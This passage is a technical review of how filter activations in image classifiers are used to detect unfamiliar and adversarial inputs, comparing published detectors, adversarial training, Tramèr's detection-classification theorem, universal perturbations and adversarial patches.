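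They measured coverage for ordinary test images, and again after adding an adversarial copy of each image. FGSM alters all pixels in a single step, BIM takes many small steps, and CW searches for the smallest change that fools the network. The table gives the share of neurons above their training maximum:

| Network and training set | Test images only | With FGSM copies | With BIM copies | With CW copies |
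|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-4, MNIST | 13.5% | 16.2% | 18.9% | 13.5% |
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 14.9% | 16.4% | 20.2% | 14.9% |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 4.6% | 10.5% | 9.8% | 4.7% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 4.7% | 7.0% | 13.1% | 5.4% |

The first column for MNIST is close to what chance would produce. With 60,000 training and 10,000 test images from the same source, the highest of the 70,000 values would be expected to fall among the test images for one neuron in seven, or 14.3%. A third network, LeNet-1, was well above this, at 38.5%. Another 10,000 ordinary images would raise the expected share to 25%, more than the FGSM or BIM copies achieved. The copies resemble their originals, so they are not equivalent to new images, but the comparison shows that coverage can rise without abnormal inputs. Ma and colleagues did not report a control with additional ordinary images.

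On ImageNet, the larger test set cannot explain the whole increase in coverage. A second set of ordinary images would on average at most double ResNet-50's coverage, to 9.4%, but BIM raised it to 13.1%. The share of neurons more than one standard deviation above their training maximum rose from 1.3% to 6.1%. BIM also produced unusually low responses. The share of neurons below their training minimum, calculated by combining the two coverage measures, rose from 3.5% to 9.9%. CW hardly changed either share.

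These figures describe whole test sets. A few extreme images could account for most of the coverage, so the figures do not measure how many images exceeded a limit.

Later papers, including *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), are sceptical of coverage as a sign of faults. *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (2018) argues that a yes-or-no limit ignores how far an image's activations depart from those seen in training. *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing* (2023) reports that prioritizing test images by coverage is neither effective nor efficient. Some newer criteria replace the hard limits with an estimate of how common each activation is. One of these, Neuron Activation Coverage, appears in the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025).

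### Adding up the violations

A detector can also measure how far an image leaves its ranges and add up the amounts, so that one tiny violation no longer decides the outcome. Sastry and Oore (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, do this for pairs of channels. For channels k and m in the same layer, they compute

G(k, m) = ( sum over all positions of a(k)^p · a(m)^p )^(1/p)

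for each order p from 1 to 10. The values for all pairs form a Gram matrix. Its diagonal, where k = m, describes single channels. At order 1, a diagonal value is the squared length of the channel's map, while at high orders it approaches the squared peak. The spiky example map from the first section, with its single response of 9.8, scores 96.0 at both order 1 and order 10. The even map, with 1.5 everywhere, drops from 110.3 to 3.3.

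For each class, Sastry and Oore record the minimum and maximum of these values over the training images that the network assigns to it. A new value inside the range counts as zero. Outside it, the deviation is

- (minimum − value) / |minimum| for a value that is too low
- (value − maximum) / |maximum| for a value that is too high

The detector adds up the deviations in each layer, divides each layer's sum by its average on held-out normal images, and adds the results across layers. On the diagonal, where values cannot be negative, a low value contributes at most 1 but a high value can contribute any amount, so very high values can dominate the total. For example, if the training range is 2 to 10, a value of 0 adds 1 and a value of 50 adds 4.

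The detector's average FPR95 was 4.3% over 24 comparisons, using a ResNet and a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or house numbers. Using only the diagonal instead of the full matrix gave 4.6%, so the pairs add little. Replacing the ranges with squared distances from the training average raised the FPR95 to 10.1% for the full matrix and 13.4% for the diagonal.

These averages leave out the hardest cases. The CIFAR-10 ResNet had an FPR95 of 67.2% on CIFAR-100 images, and the CIFAR-100 ResNet had an FPR95 of 87.9% on CIFAR-10 images. *Why Should we Combine Training and Post-Training Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2019) notes the same weakness on images close to the training data.

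Sastry and Oore found early layers much more informative than late ones, whereas clipping helped only near the output. Early filters respond to edges and textures, and several of the unfamiliar datasets consist of larger photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. The detector may therefore be responding partly to how an image was produced. That would also explain its poor results on CIFAR-100, whose images closely resemble CIFAR-10's in format and style. Sastry and Oore did not test this explanation.

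High orders, which emphasize strong responses, improved detection in 24 of 28 comparisons, which suggests that strong responses carry more information than weak ones. But a channel's strongest response can also be too low for the predicted class, and Sastry and Oore do not give separate results for responses that are too high and those that are too low.

### One maximum and one minimum per layer

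Berglind, Das and colleagues (2022), in *XOOD*, reduce the number of checks drastically by keeping only two values per layer. Their simpler detector, XOOD-M, works as follows:

1. Just before each activation layer, find the largest and the smallest value over all channels and positions. A ResNet-34 has 33 ReLUs, so this gives 66 numbers per image.
2. Apply a Yeo-Johnson transform to each number. This is a power function, fitted to the training images, that makes a skewed distribution more symmetrical.
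3. Rescale each number to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the training images.
4. Compute the distance of the resulting vector x from the average μ of the correctly classified training images:

distance = √( (x − μ)ᵀ (M + C · I)⁻¹ (x − μ) )

M is the matrix of covariances between the numbers, and I is the identity matrix. With C = 0, this is the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, which is much larger for unusual combinations. For example, suppose the maximums of two layers have a correlation of 0.9. If one maximum is a standard deviation too high and the other a standard deviation too low, the squared distance is 19 times what it would be if both were a standard deviation too high. With C = 10, the value Berglind and colleagues use, the ratio is only 1.2. They compared values of C on the same unfamiliar sets they used for testing, so the results of XOOD-M may be slightly too favourable.

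XOOD-L replaces the distance with logistic regression, a simple classifier that learns a weight for each input. Each number provides two inputs, the amount above its usual value and the amount below, so the two directions can have different weights. XOOD-L trains on normal images and versions distorted by rotation, blending, noise or blur, and learns to separate the images that the network classifies correctly from those it gets wrong.

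The table gives the average FPR95. The columns for small images cover networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers, and the last column averages the four photograph sets that Sun and colleagues used:

| Detector | ResNet-34, small images | DenseNet, small images | ResNet-50, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 55.7% | 51.8% | 65.2% |
| Gram matrices | 7.1% | 6.9% | – |
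| XOOD-M | 3.5% | 5.1% | 51.1% |
| XOOD-L | 5.2% | 3.6% | 41.5% |
| ReAct | – | – | 30.7% |

XOOD also adds only about 30% to the computing time, while the Gram matrices multiply it by about 20 or more. But its advantage in accuracy does not carry over to ImageNet, where ReAct was better on three of the four sets. On the fourth, Textures, XOOD-M had an FPR95 of 29.0%, compared with 45.7% for ReAct. Both versions of XOOD rejected all images of Gaussian noise on this network, while the energy score accepted all of them, with or without clipping.

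The averages for small images again exclude comparisons between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, XOOD-M had a below-chance AUROC of 43.1% for CIFAR-10 images, because their extremes tended to be more typical than those of the CIFAR-100 images.

Berglind and colleagues also tested which statistics XOOD-M needs. These are the AUROCs for ResNet-34:

| Training set | Maximums and minimums | Maximums only | Minimums only | Sums only |
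|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.70% | 99.59% | 99.63% | 97.67% |
| CIFAR-100 | 98.42% | 97.40% | 98.17% | 92.20% |
| House numbers | 99.77% | 99.60% | 99.43% | 99.54% |

Maximums alone work nearly as well as maximums and minimums together, but so do minimums alone. The ReLU turns the minimums into zeros, so they don't affect later layers. An extreme value can therefore help identify an unfamiliar image without contributing to the network's error.

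Even the version that uses only maximums does not show that detection depends on high values, because the distance treats a maximum that is too low the same as one that is too high. In the ResNet-34, the maximums for CIFAR-10 images formed a single hump, and those for unfamiliar images lay on either side of it. A detector that flagged only unusually high maximums would miss the images on the lower side. The weights in XOOD-L could show which side is more informative, but Berglind and colleagues do not report them.

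### Combining extremes with penultimate features

An overlapping group of researchers addressed the weakness on near-OOD images. Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues (2026), in *COMBOOD*, combine the distance based on extremes with a nearest-neighbour distance between penultimate-layer vectors. They first scale each of these vectors to length 1, which removes information about the strength of the responses, and they argue that the extremes restore some of it. With kd as the distance to the k-th nearest training image, md as the distance based on extremes and n as the number of features, the score is

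score = −√n · log(kd) − md² / 2 − a constant

Their results for the separate parts isolate the contribution of the extremes, assuming that the figures for the Mahalanobis part come from the extremes, as the description of the method implies. The table gives average AUROCs:

| Training set and type of unfamiliar image | Extremes | Nearest neighbours | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 84.77% | 90.64% | 91.13% |
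| CIFAR-10, far | 90.50% | 92.96% | 94.64% |
| CIFAR-100, near | 70.82% | 80.18% | 78.76% |
| CIFAR-100, far | 79.47% | 82.40% | 85.86% |
| ImageNet, near | 62.77% | 80.81% | 81.38% |
| ImageNet, far | 88.18% | 98.01% | 98.44% |

The extremes were the weaker part in every row. On ImageNet-O, one of the near sets, their AUROC was 50.63%, close to chance. Adding them helped most on the far sets for the two CIFAR networks, but made detection worse on near images for CIFAR-100. The averages combine very different results, though. With the CIFAR-100 network, the extremes reached 98.78% on house numbers, compared with 84.15% for the nearest neighbours, but only 60.36% on handwritten digits, compared with 82.36%. As in XOOD, the distance counts departures in both directions, so these results do not isolate the effect of high values either.

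### Searching for an unusual group

An image may also make several hundred filters respond somewhat more strongly than usual while each stays within its range. *Subset Scanning Over Neural Network Activations* (Speakman et al., 2018) searches for such groups. The method converts each unit's activation into a p-value by comparing it with the same unit's activations on a background set of normal images. If the p-value is the share of background images with an equal or higher activation, only high activations get low p-values, and 0.01 means that the activation is in the top 1%. A two-sided p-value would also be low for unusually low activations.

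The scan looks for the group of units whose p-values are hardest to explain by chance. A layer with 2,048 units has 2^2048 possible groups, far too many to try. But the best group always consists of the units with the lowest p-values, so it is enough to sort the units and compare 2,048 groups. With a common scoring function, the Berk-Jones statistic, the score of a single image essentially comes down to

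score = the maximum over α of k(α) · log(1/α)

where k(α) is the number of units with a p-value of at most α.

For a normal image and 2,048 independent units, k(α) is about 2,048 · α, which gives a score of about 753. If 200 units have activations in their top 1%, the score is at least 200 · 4.6, or about 921, and the image stands out. One unit with a p-value of 0.0001 contributes 9.2 at α = 0.0001 and leaves the maximum unchanged. Subset scanning can detect a moderate rise across many units but can overlook an extreme spike in one. Correlated units make the scores of normal images vary more, so the alarm threshold should come from the scores of real images.

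Speakman and colleagues applied the scan to adversarial noise in CIFAR-10 images, using a simple convolutional network. They observed an interference pattern in which anomalous activations in shallow layers suppressed the original image's activation structure in deeper layers. A search for high activations alone could therefore detect an adversarial image in an early layer but miss it in a later one.

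## Small adversarial perturbations

Changes too faint for a person to notice can make a classifier err because each filter adds them up. For example, a first-layer filter might have 147 weights with an average size of 0.05. If an attacker shifts every colour value in the filter's patch by 8/255 (about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1), up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the filter's output rises by 147 × 0.05 × 8/255, or about 0.23. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the output by only about 0.02.

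Reversing the sign of every change lowers the output by 0.23. The arithmetic is therefore no reason to expect perturbations to raise responses rather than lower them, and researchers have measured both.

### Weaker extremes on ImageNet

Li and Li (2016), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, built an early detector based on filter outputs. They altered 4,000 ImageNet photographs with an attack called L-BFGS, after the optimization method it uses. For a chosen wrong class, the attack looks for the change r that minimizes

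c · (size of r) + (classification loss for the wrong class)

where the constant c sets how much weight the attack gives to keeping the change small.

They first examined the responses in a late, fully connected layer of a VGG network, using principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds combinations of responses and ranks them by how much they vary between images. In the first 500 to 700 combinations, adversarial images had less extreme values than ordinary images. In the last 1,000 to 1,500, where ordinary images hardly differ, adversarial images had more extreme values, some of them 5 or 10 standard deviations from the mean.

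A combination of responses can be unusual even if no single unit responds strongly. Suppose two units normally respond almost equally, and the difference between them has a standard deviation of only 0.1. Responses of 1.2 and 0.8 may both be ordinary, but their difference is four standard deviations from zero. A classifier that used these rare combinations distinguished normal from adversarial images with more than 99% accuracy. Li and Li did not pursue this approach because an attacker who knew about it could evade it.

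The class scores of the adversarial images were lower too. Ordinary images had, on average, about one class with a score above 20, while only about 1% of the adversarial images had any. The softmax still assigned the wrong class a probability of over 90%, because the scores of all the other classes had fallen even further. For example, if the two highest scores of an ordinary image are 22 and 17, the leading class gets a probability of 99.3%. If those of an adversarial image are 12 and 5, it gets 99.9%. The energy scores of the two images would be about 22 and 12, so a detector based on them would rate the adversarial image as less familiar, even though the network is more confident about it.

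### A cascade of layer statistics

For their detector, Li and Li treated a filter's outputs at all positions in one image as a sample from a distribution. This let them compute statistics from a single picture. In each convolutional layer they recorded:

- the smallest and largest output of each filter
- the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of its outputs
- the average absolute value of each PCA coefficient, divided by that coefficient's standard deviation on normal images

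A layer has as many PCA coefficients as filters, so this gives six numbers per filter, or 384 for the 64 filters in VGG-16's first layer.

A cascade of classifiers, one per convolutional layer, then checks the image. The first classifier uses only the statistics of the first layer. If it judges the image normal, the check ends there. Otherwise the image goes on to the second classifier, which also gets the second layer's statistics, and so on. The detector flags an image only if every stage finds it suspicious, so the rates multiply:

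share of normal images flagged = f(1) · f(2) · …

share of adversarial images flagged = t(1) · t(2) · …

where f(m) and t(m) are the shares that stage m passes on. If each of nine stages passed on half of the normal images and 98% of the adversarial ones, the cascade would flag 0.2% of the normal images and 83% of the adversarial ones. Most normal images leave early. In initial experiments with VGG, the first layer was enough to clear more than 80% of them without letting any adversarial image through.

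Using a single layer gave weaker results, and the best layer differed between networks. With AlexNet, an older network with five convolutional layers, accuracy rose from 57.5% at the first layer to 79.0% at the last. With VGG-16, accuracy peaked at 84.1% at the second layer and stayed between 71% and 75% from the fifth layer on.

The table gives results for the whole cascade. The AUROC measures how well it separates normal from adversarial images. The VGG-16 value comes from slides by Fuxin Li, *Characterizing adversarial examples in deep networks with convolutional filter statistics*.

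| Network | Attack in training | Attack in testing | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | L-BFGS | L-BFGS | 83.4% | 90.7% |
| VGG-16 | L-BFGS | L-BFGS | 90.7% | 93.5% |
| AlexNet | L-BFGS | evolved images | 97.3% | 98.2% |
| ResNet-50 | DeepFool | DeepFool | – | over 90% |

The accuracies make detection look better than it is. The L-BFGS test set had 5,000 normal and 2,000 adversarial images, so a detector that called every image normal would have been right 71% of the time.

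An evolutionary algorithm produced the images in the third row from scratch, and to a person they look like abstract patterns rather than slightly altered photographs. Li and Li present the row as evidence that the detector transfers to an attack it wasn't trained on, but it shows that the detector recognizes unnatural pictures, not that a detector trained on one kind of faint perturbation would catch another. DeepFool does produce faint perturbations, but for that test Li and Li also trained the detector on DeepFool images.

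The detector uses both low and high values. In the first layer of AlexNet, adversarial images made with L-BFGS had smaller extremes on average than normal images. Li and Li suggest that the attack weakens strong signals from the original picture, and Li describes it in his slides as manipulating pixels "to lower the magnitude of certain outputs". A detector that flagged only abnormally high responses would miss such images.

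They also tried to undo the attack by replacing each pixel with the average of the 3 by 3 pixels around it. The network's top five predictions then included the correct class for 73.0% of the adversarial images, up from almost none. The figure for the original photographs was 86.5%. They argue that averaging removes the perturbation and lets the weakened responses recover. The result is consistent with this explanation but doesn't confirm it, because averaging would also remove a fine-grained perturbation that had strengthened responses.

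### More channels respond in the penultimate layer

However, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) found higher activations for adversarial versions of CIFAR-10 test images than for the originals. The average pooled response was higher in most of the 512 channels in the penultimate layers of both networks tested, a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16. The adversarial images were made with PGD, an attack that takes many small steps to increase the network's loss while keeping every colour value within a fixed distance of the original.

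The adversarial images also activated channels more evenly. Bai and colleagues counted a channel as active if its response exceeded 1% of the highest response among all channels. Within a class, ordinary images almost always activated some channels and rarely activated others. The adversarial versions activated the rarely used channels much more often and the usual ones somewhat less often. The increase therefore comes largely from normally inactive channels rather than from a few abnormal peaks.

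The spread is better established than the increase in strength. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) made similar plots in *CIFS* and explain that they divided the channel averages by the largest one. Bai and colleagues don't mention this step, but the scales of their plots also run from 0 to 1. If they divided each group by its own maximum, an even pattern would look stronger than it is. For example, averages of 4, 1 and 1 for ordinary images would become 1, 0.25 and 0.25, while averages of 2, 1 and 1 for adversarial images would become 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The second and third channels would seem to respond twice as strongly to adversarial images, although no channel's response had increased.

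### Channels that count against the right class

Yan and colleagues asked which channels the perturbation activates. They define a channel's relevance to a class as the rate at which the class score changes with the channel's response:

relevance(k) = (change in the class score) / (small change in the response of channel k)

If raising a channel by 0.01 lowers the score for "cat" by 0.03, the channel's relevance to "cat" is −3. In the penultimate layer, the relevance is the weight w(c, k) in the final linear layer. Earlier layers have no such fixed weight, so relevance there is measured by adding the same small amount to every position of a channel and calculating the effect on the scores of a small auxiliary classifier attached to that layer.

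In an undefended ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, ordinary images strongly and frequently activated channels with positive relevance to the correct class. PGD images, all of which the network misclassified, amplified the channels with negative relevance.

This partly follows from arithmetic, because an attack can lower the right class's score only by weakening channels with positive weights or strengthening channels with negative ones. The measurement shows that the attack does strengthen the negative channels, rather than only weakening the positive ones.

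A simplified example shows how a range check can miss a small adversarial perturbation. Suppose channel 1 has a weight of 1 for "cat" and −1 for "dog", and channel 2 has the opposite weights. A photograph of a cat produces responses of 2 and 0.5, which gives "cat" a score of 1.5 and "dog" a score of −1.5. After the attack, the responses are 0.5 and 2, and the scores are reversed. The highest response, the average and the feature norm do not change. A response of 2 in channel 2 is not unusual either, because dogs often produce it. It is abnormal only for a cat, but the detector has only the predicted class, "dog", for which the responses are normal.

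Activity in rarely used channels suggests that real adversarial images don't fit this pattern so neatly. A detector can look for mixtures of responses that no class normally produces. Like Li and Li's PCA method, it would then rely on unusual combinations rather than on the height of individual responses.

### What adversarial training changes

The most dependable defence in these studies is adversarial training, which creates adversarial images during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. It looks for the weights that minimize

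the average over training images of ( the highest loss within distance ε of the image )

with ε usually set to 8/255 per colour value. Yan and colleagues found that a ResNet-18 trained in this way classified 46.6% of PGD images correctly, compared with 0% for the undefended network. Its responses to adversarial images were closer to those for ordinary images, with stronger responses in positively relevant channels and weaker ones in negatively relevant channels. Bai and colleagues also saw the gap in response strength narrow, because responses to adversarial images fell. They attribute this to training limiting how much the deeper layers can amplify a change.

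The difference remained in both groups' results. In the plots by Yan and colleagues, about 150 of the most negatively relevant channels still responded much more strongly to adversarial images. The benefit also varied between classes, with 69.0% of adversarial cars classified correctly but only 16.7% of cats. The channels with the largest weights tended to respond most strongly for cars, while the strongest responses for cats came from channels with smaller weights.

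If the remaining excess responses cause the remaining errors, suppressing those responses should improve accuracy. Both groups tested this by multiplying each channel by a factor that depends on its importance to the predicted classes. Bai and colleagues' method, Channel-wise Activation Suppressing, raised accuracy on PGD images from 46.50% to 48.88% in their own tests. Yan and colleagues tested it against stronger attacks and found it slightly less accurate than plain adversarial training (43.22% compared with 44.72%). Their own method, CIFS, reached 48.70%.

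CIFS bases its factors on the top two predicted classes because the top prediction for an adversarial image is often wrong. With the adversarially trained ResNet-18, the correct class ranked first for 46.62% of PGD images and in the top two for 71.71%.

Much of the gain from CIFS depends on when training stops. Adversarially trained networks often become less robust late in training, and the figures above are for the final networks. When Yan and colleagues took each network at its best point in training, CIFS was only slightly ahead on ResNet-18 (49.76% against 49.47%) and was behind on a WideResNet (52.03% against 54.17%). CIFS may therefore mostly prevent the late decline. These experiments are weak evidence that excess responses in negatively relevant channels cause the errors that remain.

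### Why the direction differs between attacks

Kang and colleagues report that adversarial images are an exception to the usual fading of responses. When they altered MNIST digits with the single-step attack FGSM, the altered images produced larger responses in every layer than the original digits did, and the network's outputs moved away from the constant guess instead of towards it.

One proposed explanation is that the attack pushes the responses into closer alignment with the network's weights. A rotated digit or a noisy photograph usually doesn't align with the directions that a layer amplifies, but an attack uses the network's weights to decide how to change each pixel, so it can target those directions. This remains a hypothesis, and the experiment covered only one small network and simple images.

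The choice of attack may explain much of the disagreement with the L-BFGS results. FGSM and PGD aim to maximize the loss within an allowed distance, while L-BFGS and CW also aim to keep the change small. In Ma and colleagues' coverage measurements on ImageNet, FGSM and BIM similarly pushed many more neurons above their training maximum than CW did.

Layer depth is a less likely explanation, because L-BFGS lowered both the extremes in AlexNet's first layer and the class scores at the end of VGG. Differences in the training data and network remain possible explanations, since the CIFAR-10 and MNIST experiments had no counterpart to L-BFGS. Running both kinds of attack on one network and recording the responses in every layer would distinguish between these explanations.

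### Counting mild departures in both directions

A detector need not know the direction in advance. Manohar-Alers, Feng and colleagues, in *Using Anomaly Feature Vectors for Detecting, Classifying and Warning of Outlier Adversarial Examples*, present a detector called DeClaW that measures both tails of the distribution. It reads the values entering the last batch normalization step of a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10, which has 640 channels of 8 by 8 positions there, or 40,960 values per image. It converts each value into a number of standard deviations above or below the channel's usual mean. From these it computes 176 features, such as:

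- how many values lie at least one standard deviation above the mean, and how many at least one below
- the sums of the values in each tail
- how the whole histogram differs from that of ordinary images

A small neural network then decides whether the image is clean or adversarial, and which kind of attack produced it.

On a bell curve, about 16% of the values in an ordinary image, or some 6,500 of the 40,960, lie more than one standard deviation above the mean. With so many values, even a small change in that share can be detected. If the values were independent, chance would typically move the count by only about 74, so an increase from 16% to 17%, or about 410 values, would stand out clearly. Real responses are correlated, so the chance variation is larger, but the same principle explains how a detector can work when the histograms of clean and adversarial images look almost the same.

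Manohar-Alers and colleagues trained and tested DeClaW on 11 attacks. It recognized 96% of adversarial images and 93% of clean ones. After they grouped similar attacks, it also identified the correct group about 93.5% of the time. Different attacks therefore leave different traces, so a single threshold on high activations is less promising.

The result may be overstated for two reasons. The detector was trained on all 11 attacks. Also, the clean examples were all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images, most of which belong to the standard training set, while the adversarial images all came from the same 10,000 originals. Some of the measured difference could therefore reflect whether the classifier had been trained on an image.

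If one image in 1,000 were adversarial, only about 1.4% of flagged images would be adversarial with a 7% false alarm rate. Manohar-Alers and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test DeClaW against an attacker who knows about it.

### A limit that applies to every detector

Many published detectors failed when researchers tested them against attackers who knew about them. Tramèr (2021) gives a reason to expect this in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. He proves that a detector that reliably catches perturbations up to size ε could be turned into a classifier that correctly labels images with perturbations up to ε/2. Nobody knows how to build very robust classifiers, so claims of very robust detectors deserve as much suspicion as claims of very robust classifiers.

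The proof treats a detector as a classifier that can also reject an image. The detector is robust on an image if it labels the unaltered image correctly and, for every altered version within distance ε, either gives the right label or rejects it. The new classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on the image, which an attacker may have altered. If the detector accepts the image, output its label.
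2. If the detector rejects the image, search all images within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and output the label of that one.

Suppose ε is 8 brightness levels and the attacker has changed each pixel by at most 4. If the detector accepts the altered image, the label is right, because the image is within 8 levels of the original. If the detector rejects the altered image, the search must find an accepted image within 4 levels of it, because the original is such an image. The search may find a different one first, but that image is still within 4 + 4 = 8 levels of the original and the detector has accepted it, so its label must be right.

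The same reasoning appears in error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Tramèr also proves the reverse, that a classifier robust up to ε/2 yields a detector robust up to ε. A reject option therefore about doubles the size of perturbation that can be handled. The proofs don't depend on what information the detector uses, so they also apply to detectors based on filter activations.

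However, the search requires an impractical amount of computation. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so even trying only the highest and lowest allowed value for each would mean 2^3072 candidates. The theorem therefore doesn't provide a usable classifier, and robust detection could still be practical even if robust classification is not. Tramèr doubts that this possibility justifies the published claims. The new classifier needs no more training data than the detector, and the evidence suggests that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. On CIFAR-10, for example, adversarial training can already reach 100% accuracy on adversarial versions of the training images, but not on those of new images.

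He applied the result to 14 published detectors. For each, he estimated the claimed robust accuracy as at least

100% − false alarm rate − miss rate − error rate on clean images

and compared it with the best robust classifier he knew of at half the perturbation size. In 12 of the 14 cases the detector's claim implied a classifier far better than any that existed. One detector for CIFAR-10 had a claimed robust accuracy of 75%, while the best classifier at half the distance reached 30%. The main reason, according to Tramèr, is that most of the papers tested a fixed set of attacks and treated the result as if it covered every possible attack.

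Defences with a mathematical guarantee show no such gap. One certified classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% for changes up to 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% for changes up to 8/255. The detector had nearly the same accuracy for changes twice as large, which closely matches the factor of two in the theorem.

The theorem does not rule out detectors that catch particular attacks, such as those used to test DeClaW, or that catch attackers who don't know about the detector. It also requires a measure of distance in which two steps of size ε/2 never add up to more than ε. The usual measure for a conspicuous patch, the number of adjacent pixels it covers, lacks this property, so the proof does not extend to patches.

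## Universal perturbations and adversarial patches

High activations play their clearest causal role in two kinds of attack, universal perturbations and adversarial patches. A universal perturbation is a faint pattern that an attacker adds to every image, and researchers have made such patterns just by maximizing a network's activations. An adversarial patch is conspicuous but covers so little of the image that it usually has to produce strong activations to outweigh the rest.

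### A pattern that maximizes responses

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that changes a network's prediction for most images it is added to. The first method for making one, by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, works through a sample of training images and adjusts the pattern until it changes most of the predictions.

Mopuri and Garg (2017), in *Fast Feature Fool*, showed that an attacker can do without the training images. They feed the pattern to the network by itself and look for the one that minimizes

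loss = −log( m(1) · m(2) · … · m(K) )

where m(i) is the average response in convolutional layer i. The method works as follows:

1. Start with random values between −10 and 10, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 255.
2. Adjust the pattern in the direction that lowers the loss, leaving the network's weights alone.
3. Cut any value beyond ±10 back to the limit.
4. Every 300 rounds, shrink the whole pattern to ±5, because values at the limit cannot grow any further.

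Multiplying the layers' average responses favours patterns that raise the responses in every layer. If two layers average 10 and 0.1, doubling the smaller average doubles the product but raises the sum by only 1%. The search takes about one to two minutes, compared with one to four hours for the data-driven method.

In *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018) replaced each layer's average response with the length of its response vector, which gives strong responses more weight. They also tried two variants. One adds the pattern to random noise with the same average and range as real images. The other adds it to training images, so it maximizes the responses to altered photographs rather than to the pattern alone.

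The table gives fooling rates, the share of 50,000 ImageNet photographs whose predicted label changed. CaffeNet and VGG-F are older, shallower networks.

| Network | Random pattern | Fast Feature Fool | Successor, pattern alone | Successor, with noise | Successor, with training images | Data-driven method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 12.9% | 80.9% | 84.9% | 87.0% | 91.5% | 93.1% |
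| VGG-F | 12.6% | 81.6% | 86.0% | 91.8% | 92.6% | 93.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 10.3% | 56.4% | 58.6% | 71.4% | 83.5% | 78.5% |
| VGG-16 | 8.6% | 47.1% | 45.5% | 63.1% | 77.8% | 77.8% |
| VGG-19 | 8.4% | 43.6% | 40.7% | 64.7% | 75.5% | 80.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 9.0% | – | 29.8% | 37.3% | 66.7% | 84.0% |

Random patterns within the same limits changed far fewer predictions, so raising filter activations can clearly make a network err, although a changed prediction is not always an error because some of the original predictions were wrong. The attack was weakest on ResNet-152, but its fooling rate there more than doubled when the search included training images, so much of the weakness came from optimizing the pattern without them.

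Mopuri and colleagues also measured how much the patterns changed the vector of responses entering VGG-16's final layer, dividing the length of the change by the vector's original length. The ratio was 0.87 for the pattern optimized alone, 1.14 with noise and 3.17 with training images, and the fooling rates rose in the same order. A vector that changes by 3.17 times its own length must end up at least 2.17 times as long as before, so the training-image variant produces abnormally large feature norms. A ratio of 0.87 could come from a change of direction without any increase in length. Some caution is warranted because the ratio for a random pattern was only 0.0006, surprisingly low for noise that changed 8.6% of the predictions.

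An attack can succeed without high responses. The data-driven method does not optimize for them, yet it had the highest fooling rate on four of the six networks. Its patterns may still raise responses as a side effect, and neither paper reports whether they do. The L-BFGS images that Li and Li examined are better evidence, because they fooled the network with weaker extremes than those of ordinary photographs.

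It is also unclear how much of the effect depends on maximizing the attacked network's own responses. When Mopuri and Garg tested the Fast Feature Fool patterns on networks other than the one each was made for, the patterns changed 41.3% of predictions on average. On VGG-19, the pattern made for GoogLeNet had a fooling rate of 40.2%, almost as high as the 43.6% for VGG-19's own pattern. The two networks may have similar filters that the same pattern activates, or the pattern may disrupt images in some more general way. Measuring VGG-19's responses to both patterns would help distinguish these explanations.

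### Why a patch has to outvote the rest of the image

An adversarial patch is a small area of an image where an attacker can set the pixels to any values. In the physical world, it might be a sticker next to an object. The attacker searches for a patch that maximizes the average log probability of a chosen wrong class, such as "toaster", over many images and positions.

Average pooling turns this into a kind of vote. Pooling and the final linear layer are both weighted sums, so their order doesn't matter. One can apply the class weights at each position first and average afterwards:

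vote(c, i, j) = w(c, 1) · a(1, i, j) + … + w(c, 2048) · a(2048, i, j)

score(c) = the average of vote(c, i, j) over all positions + b(c)

Suppose a photograph of a cat produces a final map of 7 by 7 positions, and a patch affects four of them. The other 45 positions each contribute 1 unit to "cat" and nothing to "toaster", for a total of 45. To change the classification to "toaster", the four patch positions must contribute more than 45 units to it, an average of more than 11.25 each. If the network limits each position's contribution to 3, the patch can add at most 12, and "cat" still wins by 45 to 12.

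This result depends on several assumptions:

- The patch affects only four positions. If it affected 16, the remaining 33 would give "cat" 33 units, and the patch would need only about 2.1 per position, which is below the ceiling.
- The network averages over all positions. If it used the highest vote instead, a single position with a vote above 1 would be enough.
- The patch cannot cast negative votes. If each patch position could take as much from "cat" as it gave to "toaster", about 5.6 would be enough without a ceiling.
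- The rest of the image gives the wrong class little support. If each clean position also gave "toaster" 0.8 units, its deficit would be only 9, and 2.3 per patch position would close it.

A vote can be high without a high response in any one filter. A vote of 11.25 can come from one filter with a weight of 1 and a response of 11.25, or from 100 filters with weights of 0.1 and responses of 1.125. ReAct caps pooled responses at 1.00, which would not change even the single-filter case, because four responses of 11.25 and 45 zeros average about 0.92.

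### How far a patch reaches

The receptive field of a position is the part of the image that can influence it. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) report in *PatchGuard* that ResNet-50 has a receptive field of 483 by 483 pixels, larger than the usual input image. A patch can therefore affect the votes at positions far from it.

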